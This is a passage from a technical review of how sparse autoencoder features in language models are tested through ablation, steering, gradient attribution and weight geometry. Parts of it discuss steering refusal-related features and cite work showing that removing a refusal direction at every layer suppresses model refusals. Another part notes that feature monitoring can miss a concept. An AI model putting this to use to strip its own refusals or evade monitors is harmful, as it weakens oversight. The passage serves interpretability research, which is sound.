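Ablating every feature in a large dictionary is slow, so researchers usually start with a statistic computed from activations, such as how well a feature's firing correlates with right answers. Features chosen this way may have little effect. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports such a search for features that influence how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ablating each of 300 candidates changed the calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the 128 that ranked highest by ablation effect lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. The ablation effects were so small that the ranking may have been mostly noise.

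Guo and colleagues' proof about edits that leave the range of real prompts applies to every statistic of this type. A case with two prompts shows why. Suppose their hidden states are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the outputs are 0 and 1. Both of these formulas fit the data perfectly:

output = x

output = x − 2y

A feature with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) has readings of 0 and 0.6 on the two prompts, so it correlates perfectly with the output. Steering it by one unit raises the output by 0.6 under the first formula and lowers it by 1.0 under the second. Replacing the −2 with another number can give steering any effect, but it won't change any correlation, significance test or difference between group averages, because y is 0 in both prompts.

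Ablation has the same problem. In the groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues examined, typically more than 99 per cent of the length of the average ablation edit lay outside the observed range, although the groups were very small. The proof assumes that the researcher knows only the model's recorded activations and outputs. Knowledge of the network could rule out some of the competing formulas, but a limit on how quickly the slope may change would not, because both formulas above have a constant slope.

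A researcher with access to the model can calculate the slope directly with a backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients. The pass gives the gradient, which is the slope of the output along each coordinate of the hidden state. The dot product of the gradient with d is g, so one pass per prompt gives g for every feature in the dictionary. Guo and colleagues call the average of the edit times the gradient the intervention attribution, written α. It depends on the intervention, so one feature has different attributions for steering, zero-ablation and mean-ablation.

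### Why a probe predicts the wrong effect

To compare activation statistics with attribution on one scale, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicts the output from the feature's reading, d · h, at the final token. They multiplied the probe's slope by the change an edit makes in this reading to get ρ, the edit's predicted effect on the output.

Their decomposition of the gap between ρ and α uses four quantities. Let u be the average edit and γ the average gradient. Let v be the way the whole hidden state usually moves when the feature's reading changes by as much as the edit changes it. Let β be the slopes from a linear regression of the output on the whole hidden state. The probe implies an effect of v · β, while the attribution is u · γ + e, where e is the covariance between the edit and the gradient across prompts. Subtracting gives

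ρ − α = v · (β − γ) + (v − u) · γ − e.

The first term, which Guo and colleagues call the Stein residual, arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term arises because other features and tokens usually change along with the feature, so the probe's estimate for the feature includes their effects, even though the edit doesn't change them. The last term is zero for steering because the edit is the same in every prompt. For zero-ablation, it is the −cov(z, g) from the Paris example.

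Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column adds the effect of the full edit, derived from the formulas.

| Source of the gap | Example | Probe, ρ | Attribution, α | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1; output x³; add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | x and y always equal; output y; add 1 to x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2; output x²/4; set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

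In the last example, the probe is exactly right and the attribution is twice the correct value. The decomposition explains why the two differ, but it doesn't guarantee that the attribution is more accurate than the probe when the edit is large and the output changes nonlinearly with it.

In the four language models, the probe was the worse of the two by a wide margin. For the features with the largest probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the steering effect that Guo and colleagues measured, depending on the model. Sampling noise can't explain a gap that large, because the typical gap was smaller than the real one in all 20,000 simulations where noise was the only source of error. Noise could explain much of the disagreement about sign, but the slope and the steering effect still had opposite signs in 22 of the 80 pairs where both were clearly different from zero.

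Under ablation, the covariance term was far smaller than the other two terms, making up only 2 to 11 per cent of the three terms' summed sizes. However, it is often a large part of the ablation effect itself.

### How far the gradient can be trusted

Guo and colleagues ran small-step steering tests in which they pushed each feature by a quarter of a standard deviation of its reading. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 pairs and almost exactly the right size. This mainly checks the calculation, because the gradient gives the effect of a small enough push by definition, and these pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent.

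Larger pushes are a more useful test. When Guo and colleagues pushed each feature by its largest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for 95 to 98 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, but the measured effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half for 4 to 24 per cent. When they pushed five times as far, it differed by more than half for 65 to 74 per cent. These figures are for features selected by an importance score.

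The attribution also became worse at picking the feature with the largest effect as steering got stronger. Guo and colleagues tested this in 28 combinations of model and task. The attribution picked the right feature in all 28 when they steered by one standard deviation, in 16 at one maximum activation and in 5 at five times the maximum. Random choice would have picked it in about three.

The steering results may make the gradient look more accurate than it is, because each measurement combines a push forwards with an equal push backwards, which cancels quadratic curvature. For an output of x²/4, the combined measurement equals the gradient however large the push, but a measurement in only one direction would not. Guo and colleagues note that their measurement doesn't assess one-sided effects.

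Single-feature ablations are a stricter test because they are one-sided. The table compares the predicted and actual changes in the output for one feature and one prompt at a time. The sign columns exclude ablations that had no effect.

| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign | Correlation of gradient prediction with actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
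| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The gradient reliably predicts whether an ablation raises or lowers the output, but in the Gemma models it predicts the size of the change only moderately well. The probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the final token, and a prediction of zero counts as a miss, so the probe does worse than chance. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all the prompt's tokens, which removed most of this problem, but these probes still disagreed with the attribution's sign for 16 to 54 per cent of pairs.

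### What the gradient leaves open

Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the error of a first-order estimate is half the output's curvature along the edit, times the square of the edit's length, plus a remainder. In the x²/4 example, the first-order estimate of the change in output when x goes from 2 to 0 is −2. Adding the curvature correction of +1 gives −1, which is the exact change.

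Zhang and Wang tested such corrections on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, mostly for attention heads and similar components. The errors came mainly from nonlinear steps in later layers, and a correction that used only the component's own curvature was worse than none. The right correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, so they apply it only where the ratio of the correction to the first-order estimate is high. The ratio is 0.5 in the example, and a value near 1 means the estimate could be badly wrong in size or even in sign.

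Zhang and Wang leave the extra curvature from an SAE's encoder to future work. This omission doesn't affect the ablations and steering considered here, because the encoder only determines the size of the edit and isn't part of the layers that process it.

Saturation is harder to correct, because an output near its ceiling can be almost flat at the starting point. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 5 logits, which gives it a probability of 99.3 per cent, and a feature contributes 6 logits to that lead. Removing the feature changes the model's answer and lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 1.3. The gradient estimate is a drop of only 0.04, and the curvature correction raises it to just 0.16. Measuring the logit difference avoids the problem in this case, since the predicted and actual drops are both 6. For ceilings inside the network, Zhang and Wang's multi-step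 version is more suitable because it recalculates the gradient and curvature at points along the edit. With five steps, it reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

An ablation tests only one edit at particular tokens, so even a perfect estimate of its effect would not settle whether the feature is necessary. *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, an October 2026 preprint, studied features linked to a model's refusal to answer questions about unfamiliar subjects. In a Llama model, one feature's direction was nearly sufficient to produce a refusal, but removing it at the token naming the question's subject hardly reduced refusals. A Gemma model showed the opposite pattern.

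Backup at other tokens may explain the Llama result, since the preprint found only weak compensation by later layers. It also cites work by Arditi and colleagues on a direction that makes models refuse requests. Adding that direction at one token produces refusal. Removing it at the same token has only a weak effect, but removing it at every layer and token suppresses refusal.

Sufficiency is no easier to establish. The published steering tests that *Does the Model Use the Feature?* examined added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, so they are evidence that steering can control the model, but not of what the feature does at normal strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, adds that steering may bypass the computation that normally activates the feature.

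### How many features have an effect

The number of features that affect the output depends on the edit. If the edit replaces activations with those from another prompt, only features whose activation differs between the two prompts can have an effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 10,700 to 31,100 such features per example, or 2.5 to 7.3 per cent of the 425,984 features in SAEs at all 26 layers of a Gemma model. Steering is not limited to these features, since it also works on inactive ones.

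*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) counts the features whose average absolute value of zg passes a threshold. Taking the absolute value prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, but an inactive feature still scores zero, so the count is closer to ablation than to steering. Sarkar and Deka used 200 passages of general text and SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the smallest SAE, 328 of the 16,384 features passed, because the threshold was set to pass the top 2 per cent.

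Making the SAE 64 times wider while holding the threshold fixed increased the number of features that ever fired 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but increased the number above the threshold only 4.35-fold, to 1,427. Sarkar and Deka conclude that most of the extra features represent something in the text but add little influence on the output.

Feature splitting could produce the same result, because each piece of a split feature may fall below the threshold even though their combined effect is unchanged. Sarkar and Deka suspect that splitting is why the count fell to 171 before it rose. The result also depends on the threshold. With a threshold one-tenth as high, the count above it grew 21-fold, faster than the number of firing features, and the result failed the study's pre-registered robustness test. An appendix reports only 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth for thresholds down to a quarter of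 the original, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's 12-fold growth at three-tenths.

The scores are also a poor substitute for ablation. Their rank correlation was 0.84 with exact activation patching, but only 0.36 with zero-ablation and 0.19 with mean-ablation, the last of which was not clearly different from zero. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' result because they predicted the sign of each ablation's effect on a right answer, whereas Sarkar and Deka ranked features by their average influence on a KL divergence, which has no sign.

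The choice of text matters at least as much. In a model with 70 million parameters, Sarkar and Deka looked for 56 features that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject-verb agreement. On prompts written for that task, 55 of the 56 scored in the top 5 per cent of features, but on general text the method recovered only 4 per cent of them.

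## Geometric screens: what the weights show before any intervention

Ablation, steering and gradients all involve running text through the model, so their results depend on the text chosen. A geometric screen uses only the weights, which don't change with the text. Screens differ in what they compare and in what else they need.

| Screen | What it compares | What it needs besides the SAE |
|---|---|---|
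| Reference match | A decoder direction and a direction for the concept | A planted direction, or labelled text to train a probe |
| Vocabulary match | Encoder weights or a decoder direction and the model's token vectors | The model's input and output matrices |
| Encoder–decoder alignment | A feature's encoder weights and its own decoder direction | Nothing |
| Crowding | A decoder direction and the other decoder directions | Nothing |

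Some studies also screen features by how often and how strongly they fire, and by which other features fire with them. These statistics come from running text through the model and can change with the text, so this section doesn't count them as geometry.

### Matching a known or probed direction

Outside toy models, researchers have to estimate a concept's direction, usually with a linear probe. But the direction that best predicts the concept may have little effect on later layers.

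*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) includes a task that measures whether steering can control a model's answer when its sources of knowledge conflict. In Llama-2-7B, steering along a probe's direction raised the success rate from 38 to 65 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised the rate only from 41 to 42 per cent, while steering along a difference between average hidden states raised it to 60 per cent. A Gemma feature that closely matched the probe would have passed a screen for similarity to it, even though the probe's direction barely steers the model.

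A low cosine is not conclusive either. The "short" feature in the absorption example supplied the concept "starts with S" despite a cosine of 0.12. A feature can also match the true direction perfectly and never fire.

### Reading a feature through the vocabulary

A language model has an input vector for each token, called its embedding, and an output vector used to compute the token's logit. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation step to a feature's decoder direction and compares the result with the output vectors. Arad and colleagues use it to get their 20 tokens per feature. Liu and Deng also compare the decoder direction with the next attention layer's weights to estimate how that layer uses the feature's output.

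*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared several pairings of weights. In samples of 24 to 64 features from each of three models, decoder directions generally worked better than encoder weights. In a second test with 120 to 320 features per model, output vectors worked better than input embeddings.

The screen works best for features tied to a single word. Cho and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction with the embedding of the token that activated it most. The average cosine was 0.674 for single-token features and 0.392 for features that respond to several things. The match weakened in later layers, so a threshold chosen for an early layer may reject good features in a late one.

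Some features affect the output without promoting any particular token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found a few features at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B that point largely along directions that barely overlap with the output vectors. Ablating such features changed the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over tokens. Holding the scaling factor fixed in the normalisation step made this change smaller.

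Suppose, for example, that the hidden state has length 3 and a feature adds a vector of length 4 that is perpendicular to both the hidden state and all the output vectors. The hidden state's length rises to 5. Normalisation divides by the length, so every logit shrinks to three-fifths of its value. If one token's logit was 5 higher than another's, the gap falls to 3, and the odds between the two tokens fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1. A vocabulary match would list no meaningful tokens for this feature, even though the feature makes the model much less confident.

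### Comparing a feature's encoder and decoder

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026, preprint) proposes a screen that needs only one feature's weights. Its alignment score is the dot product of the feature's encoder weights w and decoder direction d.

The score, w · d, should be near 1 for the feature to reconstruct its own contribution accurately. If a hidden state consists only of the feature's own direction, h = 4d, and we ignore the biases, the encoder gives an activation of 4(w · d). The reconstruction is then 4(w · d)d, which equals h only if w · d = 1. With a score of 0.1, the feature would recover only a tenth of its own contribution.

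Brzozowski and Chung found that the scores in ordinary SAEs form two groups, one of well-aligned features and one near zero. They conjecture that features with scores near or below zero are artefacts of training. The score correlated at 0.65 with how closely a feature's direction reappeared in a second dictionary, a check that normally requires training another SAE. It correlated at only 0.32 with an automated measure of interpretability, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The score is therefore useful for flagging low-scoring features as suspect, but it is weak evidence that a high-scoring feature means something.

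The score also ignores the encoder bias. In the invented SAE from the first section, every feature has a score of exactly 1, yet feature 2 stopped firing when its bias dropped. To fix poor alignment, Brzozowski and Chung force every feature's score to equal 1 during training. They report that reconstruction improves and almost every feature fires at least sometimes, but the score can no longer distinguish good features from bad ones in an SAE trained this way.

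To find redundant features, researchers have to choose whether to compare encoder weights or decoder directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for decoder directions because the need for sparsity largely determines the encoder weights. An ideal SAE would merge two features with identical encoders and biases, since they would always fire together. But features can write almost the same direction even when their encoders differ, and comparing encoders would miss that overlap.

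Such features aren't necessarily redundant under ablation. Suppose one writes the Paris direction only in questions and another writes it only in lists. They never fire on the same token, so if a researcher removes one, the other can't replace it.

### What an overlap between two directions implies

Crowding measures how close a feature's decoder direction lies to others in the dictionary. The maximum cosine is the cosine to the nearest neighbour, while neighbour density is the average cosine to several of the nearest neighbours, often 50.

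Suppose two unit-length decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding 5 units along the first changes the projection onto the second by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The change would be 3.5 if the cosine similarity were 0.7, and zero if the directions were perpendicular.

A shift in the reading doesn't always change the second feature's activation. If that feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, the push raises its pre-activation by 1.5. A pre-activation of −2 rises only to −0.5, so the activation stays at zero under ReLU. If the pre-activation starts at 0.5, it rises to 2, and the activation also rises from 0.5 to 2.

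The overlap also can't change what steering adds to the hidden state, which is 5d however many neighbours d has. Deleting those neighbours from the SAE would leave the model's response unchanged. If crowding predicts that response, the reason must be indirect. For example, SAEs may place many features in regions of the hidden-state space to which later layers are especially sensitive.

### Crowding and the strength needed to steer

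In the workshop paper *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether crowded features are easier to steer. They defined a feature's steerability as the smallest steering strength that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

1. Rank features by how much more often they fire on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and keep the top 300.
2. Discard features that hardly change the model's output when clamped. Between 75 and 300 remain, depending on the model and SAE.
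3. Compute each remaining feature's maximum cosine and its neighbour density over the 50 nearest directions.
4. Steer with each feature at strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts, and record the smallest strength that reaches the threshold.

The first two steps involve running the model, so only the third is a geometric screen. The results therefore apply to features that have already shown some effect on the output.

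The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and the strength required. A negative value means that crowded features needed less.

| Model, layer and SAE size | Features that reached the threshold | Correlation among those | Correlation among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, 16,000 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, 65,000 | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | −0.394 |
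| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22, 16,000 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24, 16,000 | 54 of 100 | −0.125 | −0.149 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20, 16,000 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36, 16,000 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15, 131,000 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23, 131,000 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18, 32,000 | 98 of 113 | about 0 | +0.275 |

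Khan and colleagues emphasise the correlations among features that reached the threshold. Someone who screens features in advance doesn't know which ones will reach it, so the last column is more relevant to practical use. In that column, only Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 has a correlation stronger than −0.4.

The Qwen result has the opposite sign. Features that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, so a rule to prefer crowded features would have made the selection worse. Khan and colleagues still describe the result as evidence that geometry predicts whether a feature is steerable at all. They suggest that this SAE's training method, in which features compete for activity across a whole batch of tokens, separates the geometry from the behaviour. But the Llama SAE was trained with the same method and showed the usual sign, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

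The relationship weakened at the deepest layer tested in each Gemma model. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the same nominal strengths pushed about 2.5 times as hard as at layer 22, and the text broke down. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, nearly half the features never reached the threshold. These problems make it hard to tell whether geometry matters less in deep layers or the test worked less well there. Depth alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the relationship among responsive features in Gemma-2-2B was strongest at layer 22, about 85 per cent of the way through the model.

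Even where the correlation was clear, geometry couldn't predict the strength a feature needed. A regression on maximum cosine, neighbour density and co-activation had a cross-validated R² between −0.005 and 0.068 in four Gemma settings and −0.698 in the fifth, where zero is no better than guessing the average. The fit was poor partly because the test used only a few strengths. In the first row of the table, 87 of the 88 responsive features needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The screen was better at separating features that needed a strength of at most 3 from the rest, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.610 to 0.822.

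In the larger Gemma-2-2B SAE, neighbour density, a geometric measure, predicted the steering strength eventually needed slightly better than a steering test at low strength did. Its correlation with the strength needed was −0.435, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusal rate in that test. Co-activation provided little information. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, 59 of the 75 features never fired on the 99 prompts used to measure it. This is hard to reconcile with the first selection step, which favours features that fire often on prompts from the same pool.

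Khan and colleagues also measured refusal incompletely, because they counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". In a comparison with an independent judge on 160 responses, this method was almost always right when it reported a refusal but caught only 57.5 per cent of refusals. Khan and colleagues argue that these misses weaken the measured correlation, so the true one is probably stronger. That follows only if the misses are unrelated to crowding. If crowded features tend to produce stock refusal phrases and isolated ones politer deflections, the method would exaggerate the correlation.

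Khan and colleagues propose that crowded features are easier to steer because steering one also shifts the readings along its neighbours, which helps when the neighbours relate to refusal too. Among 73 features, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features had an average cosine of 0.129 to a refusal direction, against 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. But the refusal direction was the average of the selected features' decoder directions. A feature surrounded by other selected features would score high on both crowding and alignment with that average, so the check is partly circular. A refusal direction estimated separately, from the model's hidden states, would be a better test.

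### Crowding and side effects

Duan's *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, measured the side effects of steering, which Khan and colleagues did not. It tested 300 features in each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added one unit of each feature's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it weakly or not at all, and some were random.

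Duan used two main measures. Effect stability is the cosine similarity between each passage's logit change and the mean change, averaged over all passages. Suppose steering pushes the logits in one direction in three passages and equally far in the opposite direction in a fourth. The cosines are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the stability is 0.5. A second version ignores the signs of the cosines and gives 1, because every change lies on the same line.

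Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer's SAE whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Duan also divides this number by the size of the change in the logits, since a stronger effect on the output would usually come with more changes elsewhere.

The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 Small, crowded features disturbed more of the later features, with a rank correlation of +0.466. In Pythia-70M, crowded features had less stable effects, with a correlation of −0.360. The size of a feature's direct effect on the logits was the best predictor of collateral spread in both Pythia-70M and Llama. In Gemma, the length of the encoder weights was the best predictor of stability. Duan's main results don't include whether the correlation with crowding was positive or negative in Gemma or Llama.

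In Llama, geometry predicts an intervention's effect partly because the SAE's decoder directions differ in length, so adding one unit of a longer direction moves the hidden state further. Length alone correlated at 0.727 with the size of the change in the logits. The other three SAEs have decoder directions of equal length.

Duan then tested whether the predictors could identify clean features, meaning those with high stability and low collateral spread. Duan fitted a regression to predict these properties on some of the features and used it to rank the others. Duan then steered on new passages with the 25 to 32 features predicted to be cleanest and the same number predicted to be messiest. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant before correction for the number of tests.

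| Model | Predictors | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Geometry only | 0.610 and 0.538* | 3.49 and 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | All but activation strength | 0.879 and 0.803* | 0.682 and 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All but activation strength | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All but activation strength | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281* |

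The fuller set of predictors includes co-activation and other statistics that require text. With geometry alone, the Pythia and Llama selections each improved one measure, but neither improvement was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the Gemma selection improved neither measure. The reduction in collateral spread in GPT-2 was significant under one correction but not under a stricter one. It also disappeared when Duan doubled the steering strength, although the gain in stability remained. The Llama selection was less reliable in an SAE four times as wide, where geometry alone gave no significant improvement.

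### Cheaper to steer, but perhaps less clean

Khan and colleagues' results for Gemma and Llama suggest that crowded features need less steering strength, while Duan's results for GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that steering them has more side effects, or less predictable ones. Both could well happen if steering a crowded feature also shifts the readings of many neighbouring features. If both findings hold for the same features, a screen that picks the easiest features to steer will tend to pick ones that steer less cleanly.

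The evidence for such a trade-off is indirect. The two studies found their relationships in different models, and neither measured both properties on the same features. Duan's correlation of +0.466 also uses the raw count of disturbed features at a fixed strength. If crowded features have larger effects of every kind per unit of strength, they may cause no more disturbance than other features when each is set just strong enough to reach a given target.

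Suppose a crowded feature disturbs 12 others per unit of steering strength and reaches the target at a strength of 3, while an isolated one disturbs 8 per unit and needs a strength of 5. If disturbance grows in proportion to strength, the crowded feature disturbs 36 others and the isolated one 40. The crowded feature then reaches this target with less disturbance, even though it disturbs more features when both are steered by one unit.

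Duan's selection test in GPT-2 is better evidence for a real trade-off, because the cleaner group caused less disturbance per unit of effect. But that selection also used other measures of geometry, so crowding may not explain the difference. Khan and colleagues propose a comparison that would settle the question. It measures changes on unrelated benchmarks both at each feature's own smallest effective strength and at one low strength for all features. The measurement at each feature's own strength matters more for someone who wants a particular amount of refusal with little else changed.

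### Steering with a feature and its neighbours

Liu, Wang and Zou add a feature's close neighbours to the steering vector, because if an SAE has split one concept among several features, steering with only one of them may leave out part of the concept.

Liu, Wang and Zou's method works with any score that ranks features for a task, such as the difference in average activation between good and bad responses. A standard approach keeps the k highest-scoring features. Their method takes a smaller core from the top of the ranking and adds each core feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, drawn from a larger pool of candidates, until it has k features. It multiplies a neighbour's contribution by its cosine similarity to the closest core feature, so a neighbour with a cosine of 0.3 gets 30 per cent of its usual weight.

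Liu, Wang and Zou applied this to four scoring methods and three tasks in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (median about 1.2). Seventeen of these gains were significant at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), and fluency hardly changed. The method also helped in 11 of 12 comparisons in the larger Gemma-3-12B.

The gains seem to depend on choosing neighbours, not just on adding more features. In a separate test of making Gemma-2-2B's text less toxic, replacing the neighbours with random features from the same pool lowered the success rate by 2.0 to 6.1 points. Selecting ten times as many features by score also did worse.

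That supports using cosine similarity to build a steering vector, but it is weaker evidence that neighbours share a meaning. Liu, Wang and Zou calculate that random directions would almost never have a cosine above 0.24 in their Gemma SAE, and the neighbours they selected averaged above that. But learned directions are not random, and among the features Khan and colleagues selected from a 65,000-feature SAE for the same model, the average cosine to the nearest neighbour was 0.547.

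The published examples also show that a higher cosine does not always mean a closer meaning. A feature labelled as medical test results had a cosine of 0.442 with one for punctuation that marks pauses. A feature for frustration or anger had a cosine of only 0.201 with one for profanity and strong negative emotions, although their meanings are more closely related. A cosine threshold between these two values would keep the first pair and reject the second. The labels come from Neuronpedia and may be wrong.

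### Encoders and later layers

Decoder cosines can miss relations between features at different points in a model. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, report preliminary tests of this in Pythia-160M. Each layer of the model contains a block called an MLP, which adds an update to the hidden state. Droste and colleagues trained one SAE on the hidden state before layer 8, one on the MLP's update and one on the hidden state after the layer. They then looked for sets of three features in which a feature from the earlier hidden state and one from the update jointly predicted a feature from the later hidden state.

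To test each set, they removed the update feature on tokens where the first two features were both active, and measured the activation of the third. They called an effect strong if the third feature's activation changed by an average of at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 sets, 38,125 met this threshold.

When the cosine between the update feature and the third feature was at least 0.7, 70 per cent of the sets had a strong effect, compared with 14.5 per cent overall. But most strong effects occurred without a high cosine. In 88.0 per cent of them, both of the first two features had a cosine below 0.7 with the third, and in 62.1 per cent both cosines were below 0.4. In Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked sets, the corresponding figures were 53.6 and 18.9 per cent.

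Some of these misses come from comparing the wrong weights. Removing an update feature with activation z and decoder direction d lowers the third feature's pre-activation by z(w · d), where w is the third feature's encoder weights. The third feature's decoder direction doesn't appear in this formula. If z is 5 and w · d is 0.8, the pre-activation falls by 4, even if the two decoder directions are perpendicular. A screen that compared encoder weights with decoder directions might find many of the effects that a decoder cosine misses.

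Even that screen would need the activation z on a particular token and the third feature's pre-activation before the edit, and the weights give neither. If that pre-activation was already below the threshold, the third feature was inactive and lowering its pre-activation by 4 changes nothing.

No single dot product gives a direction's effect over a longer path through the model, because the response to that direction varies with the prompt. Droste and colleagues found that removing a feature from the earlier hidden state strongly changed the paired update feature in 92 per cent of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. This effect has to pass through the MLP's nonlinear step.

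## All three tests on features whose true meaning is known

In a toy model, researchers know each concept's exact direction, so a poor reference direction can't distort the results of a geometric screen. In a single-author preprint of July 2026, Bal uses such a model to run a geometric screen, an ablation and a steering test on the same features.

The toy model compresses 32 artificial concepts into a hidden state of 8 numbers. It then estimates the strength of each concept, using a final ReLU to set negative outputs to zero. It learned to represent 22 of the concepts well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the hidden states and audited a good one, which lets 4 features fire per input, and a deliberately degraded one, which lets 13 fire.

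### Four measurements for each concept

1. Cosine match: compare the concept's true direction with every decoder direction and choose the feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Record the sign separately. The concept counts as recovered if the absolute value is at least 0.90.
2. Fired fraction: present 500 inputs that contain only this concept, and record the share on which the matched feature fires.
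3. Ablation specificity: on inputs of the same kind, set the feature's activation to zero. Divide the drop in the concept's output by the average absolute change in the other concepts' outputs.
4. Signed steering specificity: on inputs without the concept, force the feature's activation to a fixed value, which is negative if the cosine was negative. Divide the rise in the concept's output by the average absolute change in the others.

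Bal presents the last three in increasing order of causal strength.

The specificity ratios can mislead because averaging over 31 other concepts can hide a large effect on one of them. Suppose an ablation lowers the target's output by 1, lowers one other concept's output by 1 and changes nothing else. The average change across the other concepts is 1/31, so the specificity is 31, even though the ablation affected an unrelated concept as much as the target.

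### Two concepts on one axis

The good SAE recovered all 22 concepts, but two of the matched features never fired for their concept. One of them, feature 78, matched concept 8 with a cosine of −0.9997. It fired on none of the 500 inputs, so ablating it had no effect, but forcing its activation to a negative value raised the output for concept 8, with a specificity of 310.

The toy model placed concepts 1 and 8 at opposite ends of one line, as an antipodal pair. Feature 78 points toward concept 1. It fired on every input that contained concept 1, and ablating it on those inputs had a specificity of 535.

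A simplified case shows why the tests disagree. In it, concepts A and B share a line, and one SAE feature has no bias and uses d as both its encoder weights and its decoder direction. A alone gives the hidden state h = 2d, and B alone gives h = −2d. The model's output for A is d · h and its output for B is −d · h, with negative values set to zero. The last two rows of the table apply to inputs that contain neither concept.

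| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with d | +1 | −1 |
| Pre-activation when the concept is present | 2 | −2 |
| Activation when the concept is present | 2 | 0 |
| Change in the concept's output after ablation | −2 | 0 |
| Change after forcing the activation to +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Change after forcing the activation to −1 | 0 | +1 |

For concept B, the feature does not fire and ablating it has no effect, but it passes a screen that ignores signs and a steering test with a negative push. A researcher who made the sign error described earlier and pushed in the positive direction would measure exactly zero effect on B, because the final ReLU hides the change. Ablation and steering would then agree, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the direction has no influence on B.

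Liu and Deng call the encoder's job reading and the decoder's job writing, and Bal separates failures in one from failures in the other. A feature is read-inert for a concept if the encoder never activates it when the concept is present, and write-inert if pushing along its direction doesn't change the concept's output. Feature 78 is read-inert for concept 8 but not write-inert. Absorption can also keep a feature from activating when its concept is present, but it requires one concept to be nested inside another, whereas this failure only requires two unrelated concepts to share a line.

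Bal found the same split in five cases, two in the good SAE and three in the degraded one. All five had zero ablation effect, and their steering specificities ranged from 143 to 310. Two of the concept pairs appear in both SAEs, so the five cases are not independent, and the evidence comes from three pairs in one toy model.

### What the steering success supports

Steering with a negative activation shows that the axis can control concept B, but not that the feature represents B, because the encoder can never produce a negative activation. The test also doesn't use the encoder, so a researcher who took the vector −d from a linear probe would get the same result without an SAE.

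In this toy model, the steering result adds little evidence beyond the cosine match. The model computes each concept's output from that concept's own direction, so steering strongly enough along a vector that matches the direction almost perfectly must raise the output. This would not follow in a language model, because later layers can respond to the vector in many ways.

The very high specificities probably also come from the toy model's geometry. The line through an antipodal pair tends to overlap little with other concepts' directions, so a push along it has little effect on them. The exception is the opposite concept in the pair, which lies on the same line. If that concept is absent, its output is already zero, and the final ReLU keeps it there.

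If the opposite concept, A, is present at strength 2, subtracting d lowers A's output from 2 to 1 and leaves B's output at 0. Adding B and removing A are the same edit, so the edit's effect depends on which concept the input already contains.

A developer could still use the feature to steer toward B if its label described both ends of the direction. But monitoring the feature's activation would never detect B.

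### Whether an SAE has to share one feature

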